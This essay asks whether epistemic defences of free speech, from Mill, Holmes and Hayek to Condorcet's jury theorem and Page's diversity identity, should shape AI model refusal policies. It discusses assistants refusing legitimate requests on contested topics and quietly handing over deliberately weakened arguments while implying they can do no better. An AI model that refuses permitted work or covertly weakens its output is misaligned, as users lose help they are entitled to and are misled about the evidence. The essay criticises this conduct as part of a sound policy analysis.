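# What epistemic justifications of free speech imply for model refusal policies

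## What a refusal is and what an epistemic case for free speech claims

The companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to decline some requests. They write rules about which ones, and these rules now cover political and scientific disputes as well as weapons and crime. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about the related matter of government restrictions on speech. One of the oldest defences of free speech in that debate is that a society will find out more of what is true if people may say what they think. A newer question is whether this defence also gives developers a principled basis for deciding what their assistants should decline.

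A refusal here is any reply in which an assistant declines to produce some or all of what a user asked for, including by dodging the task. Suppose a user asks an assistant for the strongest case that the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies have disagreed about the virus's origin since 2020, but the user wants a good argument for one side and has not asked the assistant to settle the question.

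### Replies to the request

The assistant may decline outright. It may give a partial answer, for instance by mentioning that the first known outbreak was in Wuhan, which has an institute that studies bat coronaviruses, but leaving out the arguments that supporters of the theory find most persuasive. It may lay out both sides, though the user requested only one. It may make the full argument without saying whether the argument succeeds. Or it may give its own verdict, that the virus probably did, or probably did not, come from a laboratory.

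Researchers who count refusals tend to use coarser categories. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) put politically sensitive prompts to seven language models and sorted the replies into complete refusals, partial refusals, direct answers and failures (irrelevant or nonsensical text). In their typical partial refusal, the model disclaims any endorsement and then helps anyway. A both-sides essay on Covid-19 fits none of these categories well. A judge could well record it as a direct answer because it stays on topic and contains no disclaimer, but the user who asked for the strongest case has received a weaker one with a rebuttal attached to each point. Counts based on such categories will therefore probably understate refusals on disputed topics.

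The same text can also be a refusal of one request and a full answer to another. The user in the example wanted only the evidence, not a verdict. If they had asked "did the virus come from a laboratory?", an assistant that just listed the evidence would have withheld part of the answer. If the evidence is inconclusive, though, an assistant that says so and gives a rough probability has answered the question.

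*Claude's Constitution*, by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, is the document Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave, and it addresses this difference. It describes being deliberately vague to avoid controversy as epistemic cowardice, which it counts as a breach of honesty. It also says that Claude should, by default, not share its own opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. The origin of a virus is a question of fact that has become political, and it is not obvious which rule should govern it.

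Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to decline part of a task without giving reasons, but not to hand over a deliberately weakened version while implying that it can do no better. This distinction affects what users come to know. A user who is openly refused knows that there is more to find and can look elsewhere, whereas one who receives a quietly weakened case for a laboratory origin will naturally conclude that the case is weak.

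Refusals can also be one-sided. Free speech lawyers distinguish a ban on a topic, which violates content neutrality, from a ban on one position within it, which violates viewpoint neutrality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, a ban on a position is especially hard for a state to justify. An assistant that declines every question about the origin of Covid-19 resembles a ban on a topic. If it argues for an animal origin but declines to argue for a laboratory origin, it treats similar requests differently depending on which side they favour.

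### Where refusals come from

A user who reads "I can't help with that" usually cannot tell whose decision it was. Much of this behaviour comes from training, in which developers reward some replies and penalise others. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI explain that for several years developers trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This works for openly malicious requests but badly when the intent is unclear, especially in subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. The researchers propose instead training the model on whether its output is safe, which allows it to give a general answer. Yadav and colleagues note that developers can also act earlier, by filtering the text a model learns from.

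A written policy usually guides the training. OpenAI first published its policy, the Model Spec, in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it combines a few hard rules that nobody outside the company can override with a larger set of defaults that apply until a user or business customer asks for something else. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and keeps a list of seven absolute prohibitions in case that judgement fails.

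A model's behaviour can differ from the written policy. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave up to three months ahead, and the company concedes that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach a model something that contradicts it. So if an assistant declined the Covid-19 request, the refusal might reflect a considered decision or a mistake that the company would want to fix.

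Refusals can also come from two sources outside the model. The first is operators, the businesses that build products on a developer's model and can give it their own instructions. A company that runs a homework helper on Claude may tell it to stick to homework, and the helper will then decline the Covid-19 request because it is off topic. Askell and Carlsmith allow operators to restrict Claude in this way, but not to use it to deceive users with false information. The second source is filters, separate programs that screen what goes into the model or comes out of it and can block a reply that the model alone would have given. A developer's refusal policy consists of its written rules, training and filters. It does not include operators' instructions, which operators choose within limits that the developer sets.

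### Verdicts, arguments and instructions

Users who ask about the origin of Covid-19 may want different things. Some want a verdict, and others, like the user in the example, want arguments and evidence. A few might want instructions, such as a procedure for altering a coronavirus so that it spreads more easily among people. A developer can have a strong reason to refuse to give such instructions and no reason to refuse the other requests.

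The large developers already draw the line between argument and instruction. In February 2025 OpenAI said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, so long as the model does not cause significant harm, and in the same passage ruled out detailed instructions for building a bomb. Anthropic absolutely prohibits Claude from giving serious help towards biological weapons, but on political topics it wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, in terms that people on that side would recognise and support. By that standard, the user in the example should get a full, one-sided answer.

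A default of neutrality complicates this. In the April edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked what a politically neutral model should do when a user wants to debate politics. Under its later account of the Model Spec, objectivity is a default that users can set aside, but only by explicit instruction, so that everyone in the conversation can see the shift. Someone who asks for "the strongest case" has given such an instruction.

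Askell and Carlsmith think honesty would not require an assistant to decline the Covid-19 request even if the balance of evidence were against the essay's position. They distinguish sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward as true, from performative ones, which both parties understand are not a direct expression of the speaker's own view. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, so Claude does not lie by writing it, although it may add a note that the essay is not a direct expression of its own view. A verdict is a sincere assertion and has to meet the full standard of honesty. So a developer who wants its assistant to decline the request needs a reason other than the assistant's own truthfulness, such as a prediction about what readers will come to believe.

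Argument and instruction are harder to separate than the examples suggest. A good case for a laboratory origin has to discuss how laboratories collect and modify viruses, and in enough detail, that discussion would become a protocol. Most of the dispute can probably be argued in much less detail, so a high-level answer of the kind Yuan and colleagues have in mind would be useful here.

### Four ways to defend free speech

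An epistemic justification of free speech defends it by its effect on what people come to know. Other justifications appeal to something else. To compare them, suppose a government bans a book arguing that the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory.

Those who defend free speech by appeal to autonomy object that the ban treats adult readers as unable to make up their own minds and stops the author from telling others what she thinks. Democratic theorists object that citizens who govern themselves must be free to debate public matters, including how well their government supervises its laboratories. A third group argues that officials with the power to ban books will abuse it, perhaps to hide their own mistakes, which would be a reason to deny them the power even if speech had no special value. The epistemic objection is that the book may be right, or partly right, and that even if it is wrong,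 readers will understand the better explanation more fully for having seen it challenged. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). Many theorists hold several of these views at once, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers other justifications.

The epistemic justification is instrumental. It values open expression as a means to better beliefs, so it holds only if open expression improves them. The argument from distrust and some versions of the democratic argument are also instrumental, but they depend on other effects, such as whether free speech keeps officials from silencing their opponents. A defender of autonomy can oppose the ban even while granting that some readers of the book will end up with more false beliefs. A person whose only objection is epistemic would have to drop it if the ban left the public better informed in the long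 run.

The condition is comparative, which makes it easier to meet than it may sound. Few philosophers now believe that truth reliably wins an open debate. On the reading the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers, Mill didn't believe it either, and claimed that open discussion does better than an arbiter who suppresses whatever he thinks is false. Whether this is true depends on who the arbiter is and how people would form their beliefs without one, so the answer may differ between a Victorian censor and a software company.

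An instrumental argument for free speech can also give reason to object to how speech circulates, even when nothing is banned. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people who value free speech because it helps them form true beliefs have reason to worry about social media algorithms, which may promote content that holds attention and bury content that informs.

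The other families of justification are awkward to apply to an assistant, because the company behind it is not a government and it is disputed whether a refusal restricts anyone's speech at all. The epistemic justification seems easier to apply because it concerns what people end up knowing, which a private company's rule can affect just as a law can.

### How far one rule reaches

Whether such a rule affects it depends partly on how many people use the assistant. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published at the end of September, counted 1.2 billion weekly users. According to CTV News, the company had reported 900 million in late February and more than a billion active users by the end of July. The latest figure may overstate the number of people because, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI has acknowledged that people with several accounts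 or devices can be counted more than once.

The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. If half of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, and one in ten thousand of the remaining users asked about the origin of Covid-19 in a given week, the same refusal policy would still apply to 60,000 people. By contrast, a librarian who refuses to fetch a book affects the readers at one desk, and the librarian at the next desk may decide differently.

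Users can turn to another assistant, a search engine or a newspaper, and the more they do, the less one developer's refusals matter, so market concentration makes a difference. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and that use of its search function had nearly tripled in a year. Competition has since increased, so the gap may be narrower now.

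Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks with so many people at once that nudging them in one direction could make opinion more uniform. That is a reason for restraint in giving verdicts. But when an assistant declines to make an argument, that argument is also missing from many conversations at once, which gives a developer a reason not to have it refuse arguments.

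Developers must choose between such considerations, and OpenAI acknowledges that making a model more intelligent would not remove the need to choose, because the choice involves values on which people disagree. Developers need grounds that they can state and defend in public. The epistemic justification of free speech is one possible basis, and the question is whether it can determine what a model should decline, what it should not decline, or neither.

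## How free expression is supposed to pool knowledge

Whether the epistemic justification can settle anything about refusals depends on how open expression is supposed to improve people's beliefs. John Stuart Mill, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes and the economist Friedrich Hayek suggest different answers. Later theorists expressed some of these ideas mathematically, which makes the argument's assumptions easier to see.

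### Mill, Holmes and Hayek

Chapter 2 of *On Liberty* gives four grounds for leaving opinions free. The first is that a silenced opinion may be true. Mill says that suppressing it assumes infallibility, by which he means deciding the question for other people without letting them hear the other side, however sure the suppressor feels. The second is that an opinion may be mostly wrong and still contain some truth that the prevailing view lacks. Mill's example is Rousseau. Mill thought the opinions Rousseau attacked were on the whole nearer the truth, but that Rousseau had noticed something about the costs of artificial society that they left out.

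Mill's other two grounds apply even if the prevailing opinion is entirely true. People who never hear a truth contested hold it as a prejudice and could not defend it against a simple objection. In time they also forget what it means, and it becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth".

Except in geometry, where all the argument is on one side, Mill held that people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will do their utmost for them. Hearing them from one's own teachers is not enough. Where no such believers exist, someone should play devil's advocate. So a reader who is confident that the Covid-19 virus came from animals ought to hear the best case for a laboratory origin, preferably from a scientist who believes it. An essay that an assistant writes on request would be the second-best option.

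Mill thought that free discussion benefits calmer bystanders, and he conceded that it often hardens partisans. He wrote that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging, but he credited what good sense there is in human affairs to people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience.

Holmes gave his version in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), reprinted by Teaching American History. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Jacob Abrams and other Russian-born radicals, who had distributed about five thousand leaflets in New York in August 1918 attacking the American expedition to Russia and calling for a general strike. Holmes thought that a "silly leaflet by an unknown man" posed no immediate danger. More generally, he argued that people who have seen many confident beliefs fail should prefer "free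 trade in ideas", because the best test of truth is whether a thought can win acceptance in the competition of the market. He called this theory an experiment, and would have let the government step in where speech threatened immediate and serious harm.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", and that practically everyone has some of it that others lack. Prices convey some of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Hayek was writing about economic planning, but his point can also be applied to speech. A technician who remembers a broken freezer, or a doctor who treated an odd case of pneumonia one November, might know something important about a virus's origin that no official would think to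 ask about.

These accounts depend on different conditions. For Mill, one able dissenter may be enough, because what matters is that listeners can weigh the reasons. Holmes relies on a contest between ideas and treats success in it as evidence of truth, though critics doubt that the two are closely related. In Hayek's account, speakers need not disagree with anyone. Each knows something different, and the danger is that this knowledge never reaches anyone who can combine it. A ban on a discredited theory would trouble Mill even if its supporters had no new facts to report, whereas Hayek's argument gives a reason to object only if they know something that other people do not.

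### The argument in steps

The modern argument from knowledge aggregation, the combining of many people's partial information or judgments into a better collective judgment, owes most to Hayek's point. In outline it runs:

1. Information that bears on a disputed question lies scattered among many people, and no authority has all of it.
2. On such questions people judge somewhat better than chance.
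3. They do not all make the same mistakes.
4. Some process, such as voting, averaging or argument, combines their judgments so that many of the mistakes cancel out.
5. Restrictions on expression usually take more information than error out of this process, or make people's judgments more alike.
6. So a society that restricts expression will usually end up with less accurate beliefs than one that does not.

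Only the fifth step concerns restrictions. Theorems about crowds cannot establish that step on their own, but they can show what a restriction would have to do to cause harm.

Mill's first two grounds for free expression roughly fit this outline, but his last two do not, because they concern how well people understand what they already correctly believe. Refuting every premise above would therefore not refute those two.

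The argument also presupposes that the question has a correct answer. The question of whether the virus came from a laboratory has one, even if nobody ever finds it, but the question of whether abortion should be legal may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the existence of moral facts is controversial, although the mathematics would apply to any standard of correctness that does not depend on how the group reaches its decision.

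### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics begins with the Marquis de Condorcet, who asked in 1785 how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter picks the right one with probability p, and the votes are independent. Take three voters with p = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any single voter. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

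Condorcet's theorem generalises this. If p is above one half and the same for everyone, and the votes are independent, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. (The theorem covers odd-numbered groups, to avoid ties.) Accuracy approaches certainty because of the law of large numbers. In a big group the share of correct votes will almost always be close to p, and therefore above one half.

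The conclusion is suspiciously strong. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), if 100,000 voters are each right only 51% of the time, their majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Since real electorates make mistakes, Dietrich and Spiekermann infer that at least one premise must be wrong, and they attribute the error to the independence premise.

Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the theorem can also apply where nobody votes, if one reads the "votes" as privately formed opinions and the result as a claim about what most people come to believe. On this reading, a government that banned books about the laboratory theory could do harm by keeping good evidence from readers, which would lower p, or by making readers more likely to make the same errors.

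### Page's identity

Some questions ask for a number, such as the date of the first human infection. For these there is an identity that the social scientist Scott Page (2021) calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

squared error of the crowd's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. Each guess lies 25 away from the crowd's average, so the variance of the guesses is 625. Subtracting 625 from 650 gives the crowd's squared error of 25.

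To see why this always works, we can split each person's error into two parts, the difference between the guess and the crowd's average and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring their sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross terms add to zero across the crowd because guesses above the average exactly offset guesses below it. The average individual squared error therefore equals the variance of the guesses plus the crowd's squared error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) stresses that this is a mathematical fact, not an empirical regularity. Anyone who adopts the average can expect to do at least as well as someone who adopts a guess at random.

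The identity does not prove that diversity is as good as ability. Suppose the two guesses had been 100 and 110. The average is again 105 and the crowd's squared error is again 25, but the average individual error is 50 and the variance is 25. The guesses of 80 and 130 were 25 times as diverse, yet the crowd was no more accurate, because the variance and the average individual error were both higher by 600. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) likewise argues that ability and diversity have asymmetric roles in the identity.

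*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more dismissive of the identity, treating it as a rearrangement of a standard statistical formula that has no lesson about deferring to the majority. It also distinguishes arguing about two differing opinions from averaging them. That distinction matters for free speech. If two people report different figures and one admits to having misread the instrument, the sensible response is to discard that person's figure rather than average the two.

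### What correlation costs

Errors cancel more slowly when people make similar mistakes. Suppose that n sources each give an estimate that is right on average, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. The average of the estimates then has variance

σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

An average of m fully independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

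m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Every source counts in full if ρ is 0, and all of them together count as one if ρ is 1. For any positive ρ, m cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large n is.

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 sources | 100 sources | 1,000,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a million sources are worth barely more than three independent ones. A later section reports measurements of such correlations between AI models.

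The formula still assumes that the sources have no shared tendency to err in one direction, so it understates the error of a crowd that has one. Page gives a fuller version, in which the crowd's expected squared error is the square of the average bias, plus 1/n times the average variance, plus (n − 1)/n times the average covariance. Adding people shrinks only the variance term. The bias term does not change, and in a large crowd the covariance term is close to the full average covariance.

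For yes-or-no votes, the correlations between pairs of voters are not enough to determine how often the majority will be right. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski 2008) compares two ways of supplying the missing information. In one, positive correlation makes a competent jury less accurate, and adding members can reduce accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size, after which adding more improves it. In the other, correlation has no effect on accuracy.

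### Crowds with common sources

Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that Condorcet's conclusions can hold when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation stays below a certain bound. According to Kaniovski, the bound tightens as the jury grows. The majority's reliability rises with its members' competence and falls with the correlation between their votes.

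Ladha's "The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes" suggests a reason for free speech that does not depend on the silenced opinion being true. Suppose three newspapers each make different mistakes about an epidemic. Their readers will make different mistakes too, and many of these will cancel out. If a censor makes all three print the most accurate version, the average reader will be slightly better informed, but everyone will share that version's errors, so the public as a whole could end up further from the truth.

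Voters can make correlated errors even without censorship or conversation. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists late in 2007 whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to talk to one another. The economists may still all be wrong, because they have read the same misleading bank accounts and rely on the same theories. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore count votes as independent only after holding fixed everything that influences several voters at once. Votes can then meet the independence premise, but not the competence premise, because most careful people will get the answer wrong when the shared evidence is misleading.

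Their revised theorem assumes only a tendency to competence, which means that voters' chance of being right is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below one half by that margin. Under this assumption, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling that is normally below certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this ceiling is the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

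In one example, the shared evidence points the right way in 80% of cases. Each person is right 70% of the time when it does and 30% of the time when it misleads, which makes 62% overall. A majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 80%, and larger crowds do no better. This ceiling exists even though the correlation between people's answers is only about 0.11. At that correlation, by the formula for the effective number of sources, even the largest crowd is equivalent to about nine independent people. A majority of nine independent people who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 77% of the time, so the formula is a fair approximation here even for votes.

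Under the revised theorem, discussion is one of the few things that can raise the limit on a crowd's accuracy, because a fact that one person shares becomes part of everyone's evidence. If open discussion raised the share of cases with good evidence from 80% to 90%, a large crowd would be right 90% of the time, which no number of additional voters could achieve. Under Condorcet's original premises, a large enough crowd is infallible without discussion, which can only endanger the voters' independence. The revised theorem is therefore much closer to Mill's and Hayek's views than the original is.

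Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, is more optimistic about large groups. Under a suitable voting rule, a very large group will converge on the right answer despite considerable correlation, as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. Ladha's result for large groups is a special case. Pivato's condition allows strong agreement within small circles. Suppose a million people form 1,000 circles of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.5 within each circle and none between circles. Each circle is equivalent to about two independent sources, so the population is equivalent to about 2,000. More circles would increase that number. Voters connected by a social network can meet the condition if the network is not too dense, and deliberation does no harm as long as nobody has too much influence over it.

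The two results differ because Pivato's condition rules out a strong influence that reaches everybody. Which result is more realistic depends on the question. Most people learned about the origin of Covid-19 from a few agencies and published studies, so Dietrich and Spiekermann's ceiling probably applies. Pivato's condition fits questions where people can draw on their own local experience, such as whether a new drug has a common side effect.

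A little deference to a single source can make a crowd much less reliable. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone, with probability p of being right. A very large crowd is almost certain to be right only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). If p is 0.6, that threshold is one in six. Above it, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is wrong, so if the leader is no better than anyone else, a crowd of millions is right only 60% of the time.

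### When people judge badly

If people do worse than chance, Condorcet's result reverses, and adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 2%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that systematic incompetence is unstable, because people who realised they were usually wrong could simply reverse their judgments. This works for people who track how their judgments turn out, such as weather forecasters, and for errors that run across many questions. It helps less with a single question where the evidence misleads nearly everyone, because nobody yet has reason to reverse their judgment. Such cases are the best epistemic argument for restricting speech, but anyone imposing the restriction would need to know which questions they are, and Mill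 doubted that anyone was entitled to assume they knew this.

Mill estimated that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge. A majority could still be reliable if those ninety-nine guessed at random and independently. If the hundredth were always right, a majority of 100,000 people would be right about 99.9% of the time, because the random guesses would nearly balance. But Mill thought most people rely on their party, sect, church or class, and that the causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. People who form their opinions this way will make the same errors, so their errors will not balance.

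An expert who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, since the majority is right only about 79% of the time. The best voting rule weights votes by competence, so simple majority rule is ideal only in special cases, such as when everyone is equally competent.

A listener can give an expert more weight without silencing anyone. This has an advantage over letting experts decide what everyone else may hear, because the listener can change the weighting later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports David Estlund's objection to rule by the competent, which is that nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt. The objection seems at least as strong against experts who control what others read, because their readers would lose the means of checking them.

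### Diversity and communication

In 2004 Page and the economist Lu Hong defended a bolder claim, that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem solvers. In their model, a team looks for the most valuable of many possible solutions. Each member searches in a particular way, and when one gets stuck, another carries on from the same point, until nobody can find an improvement. In simulations, teams drawn at random did better on average than teams of the best individuals, who tended to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places.

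Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, under several conditions. Page lists two of them: the problem must be difficult, and the solvers must have different methods.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the Hong-Page theorem has almost no content. The pool of solvers is so large that it contains many copies of each type, so the "best" team consists of copies of a single solver, who by assumption cannot always find the best solution. The random team is big enough to include every type, and Hong and Page assume that some type can always improve on an inferior solution. The result follows almost at once and reveals little about real experts, who are not copies of one another. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* adds a theorem that ability trumps diversity under different assumptions.

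Thompson's criticism of the theorem seems right. The simulation does illustrate that a team gains little from a second member who gets stuck where the first did, but Patrick Grim and colleagues later found that its result depends on how randomly the good solutions are scattered. Neither the theorem nor the simulation supports a general rule that variety matters more than skill. A more modest result that Page cites is more useful here. Jon Kleinberg and Maithra Raghu showed that for some kinds of team task, no test applied to individuals can pick out a near-optimal team. An authority that admitted people to a debate based on their individual credentials could fail for the same reason.

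More communication can also make a group less likely to reach the right answer. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between two treatments without knowing which works better. Each scientist uses whichever looks better so far, observes the results and shares them with certain colleagues. When everyone shared with everyone, the group agreed sooner but settled on the worse treatment more often than when each scientist heard from only two neighbours. In the fully connected group, an unlucky run of early results reached all the scientists at once, so they all abandoned the better treatment and stopped collecting the evidence that would have shown it worked better.

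Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that limiting communication helps mainly in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the treatments are hard to tell apart and the group has little data.

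Even where the effect holds, it is a poor argument for censorship. Some of Zollman's scientists keep testing the option that others have given up, and this protects the community. A rule against defending unpopular hypotheses would discourage those scientists.

### Volume and independence

The aggregation argument therefore supports protecting judgment that is both independent and competent, but it gives little reason to value a large volume of speech for its own sake.

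Suppose that a hundred commentators discuss the origin of Covid-19, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.3 because they have read the same reports. Together they provide as much information as 3.26 independent sources, and removing one of them lowers that figure by less than 0.001. An equally competent person who has worked from different evidence then joins the discussion. A listener who recognises that this person's information is independent, and weights it accordingly, now has the equivalent of 4.26 independent sources. Silencing that person would deprive the listener of almost a quarter of the available information.

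Giving everyone's opinion equal weight would lose most of this benefit. If the newcomer had one vote in 101, the effective number would rise only from 3.26 to 3.32. To get the rest, listeners have to examine where people's opinions come from and how good their reasons are, which is what Mill wanted discussion to teach them. Anyone deciding which opinions to remove has the same problem, because in a count of opinions a well-informed dissenter and a crank are each one person against a hundred.

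## Why critics doubt that open competition favours truth

Listeners can give a well-informed dissenter the right weight only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones. Holmes expected competition to do much of this sorting, so that the ideas people came to accept would tend to be true. His critics doubt that people want the truth badly enough for this to happen, or that they would recognise it. Some add that the competition is unfair because a few speakers reach almost everyone. Defenders of free speech often reply that whoever restricts speech will have the same faults. This reply answers some criticisms better than others.

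### What the market rewards

Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, took the market metaphor literally. They examined the claim that people will hold more true beliefs in total if market forces alone regulate speech than if governments or private bodies also regulate it by other means. They concluded that economic theory does not support this claim, which rests partly on a misunderstanding of what competitive markets maximise.

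Economists call a market efficient when no further trade could benefit one person without hurting another. Whether a trade benefits someone depends on what that person wants. If readers prefer a thrilling story about the origin of Covid-19 to a careful one, an efficient market will supply thrilling stories. Most readers also have little reason to insist on accuracy, because they lose nothing if they are wrong about the origin of a virus, unlike a manufacturer who loses money by misjudging the supply of tin.

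Even readers who want the truth may not get it. Goldman and Cox point out that people usually pay for information before they see it, and may be unable to tell whether it is true even afterwards. They cite the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on markets where buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose an accurate report costs £10 to research, and a reader who knew it was accurate would pay £12 for it. An invented report costs £2 and is worth £3 to the reader as entertainment. If half the reports are accurate and readers cannot tell which, they will pay at most £7.50, the average of £12 and £3. That is less than an accurate report costs to research, so honest publishers leave the market and only invented reports remain, even though readers would have paid enough for reports they knew were accurate.

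Publishers can escape this trap by building a reputation, and sometimes competition forces them to be open. If a seller could easily prove that a product is good but doesn't, buyers will assume it is bad, so sellers of good products provide the proof. But Goldman and Cox note that this works only where buyers can check what a seller discloses and someone can punish lies. A laboratory accused of leaking a virus could publish its sample records, but outsiders would have trouble confirming that the records were complete.

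Lawmakers don't trust ordinary markets to produce truth either. *The Worst Test of Truth* observes that mail fraud law and securities regulation rest on the view that markets are particularly bad at identifying it, and that these laws control information more aggressively in commerce than elsewhere. This is a fair point against the marketplace metaphor, but it does not show that the same controls would work in a scientific dispute. Courts can establish whether a company hid its debts, but some scientific questions, such as where the Covid-19 virus came from, remain unresolved.

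Goldman and Cox do not conclude that governments would do better. They consider the state a suspect regulator because it may have its own interests and may not be competent to judge, and they regard most apparent cases of helpful regulation as debatable. The legal scholar Daniel Farber, whose work they discuss, had used market failure to argue for free speech. He reasoned that because people can benefit from information somebody else paid for, buyers and politicians undervalue it, so it needs special protection.

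The economic criticism weakens Holmes's argument more than Mill's. Mill wanted people to hear reasons and answer them, which differs from choosing between products. But his argument still depends on listeners who care whether the reasons are good, and a market gives them no particular incentive to care.

### Who gets heard

*The Marketplace of Ideas* (Ingber 1984) argues that ideas do not compete on equal terms. Money, mass media and upbringing favour views that support people who already have power, so these views tend to win whether or not they are true. Ingber thinks the contest mostly settles differences among elites while giving everyone else the impression of having had a say.

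Ingber finds the same bias in Holmes's legal test, which let the government punish speech that created a "clear and present danger" of serious harm. Under this test, a speech against the military draft would be protected if given to hostile army veterans but might be a crime if given to students of draft age. Speakers therefore lost protection when they might persuade their audience. American courts have protected radical speakers more strongly since 1969. Even so, Ingber notes that when American Nazis wanted to march through Skokie, an Illinois town with a large Jewish community, many commentators argued for allowing it because people would then ignore the marchers.

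One remedy is to give neglected views a right to be heard, but the marketplace metaphor is little help in deciding when to do so. *Shopping Badly* (Bambauer, 2006) describes two Supreme Court decisions that relied on the metaphor. In 1969 the court let the government require broadcasters to cover each side of public issues fairly. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers, reasoning that editors might avoid controversy rather than print replies. Ingber rejected the proposed reforms as unworkable and dangerous, in part because officials have a poor record of deciding what is true.

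Unequal access makes a view's popularity weak evidence that it is true. It also makes people's errors more alike, so there are effectively fewer independent sources. It does not necessarily make people's beliefs less accurate, because established views are often correct.

Ingber also argues that if people's experience shapes what they regard as true, discussion alone is unlikely to settle their disagreements, and whichever view prevails will do so through power. Hayek, by contrast, saw such differences in experience as useful. Both can be right about different questions. A technician can tell anyone about a broken freezer, and the listener does not need the technician's background to understand why it matters. A dispute about whether scientists deserve trust is harder to resolve this way, since each side will discount the other's witnesses.

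### How listeners judge

Bambauer's own objection concerns the listeners. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the United Nations that Iraq had chemical weapons. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had got rid of its weapons in the 1990s, and the press reported this widely. Yet in October 2004 half of Americans still believed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction or a major programme to develop them. The figure was 72% among supporters of President George W. Bush and 26% among supporters of John Kerry. In addition, 39% of Americans thought the official report had found weapons or a major programme, when it had concluded the opposite.

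Corrections can fail even when people remember them. Bambauer describes an experiment in which psychologists gave people in Australia, Germany and the United States a list of events from the Iraq war. Some had happened, some the media had reported and then retracted, and some the researchers had invented. Many of the Americans who remembered a retraction still rated the original claim as true.

Ho and Schauer (2015), in *Testing the Marketplace of Ideas*, also report that listeners are more likely to believe a confident speaker, although confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People also find a claim more credible when it is repeated or when the speaker is charismatic. Bambauer adds that extra information can make judgments worse. In simulated trials, jurors moved towards a compromise verdict when they had more verdicts to choose from, even if the additional options were irrelevant.

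One reply is that censors are fallible too. In the Iraq case, the false claim came from the government. If officials had been able to suppress whatever they considered misinformation about Iraqi weapons in early 2003, they would probably have suppressed the people who were right.

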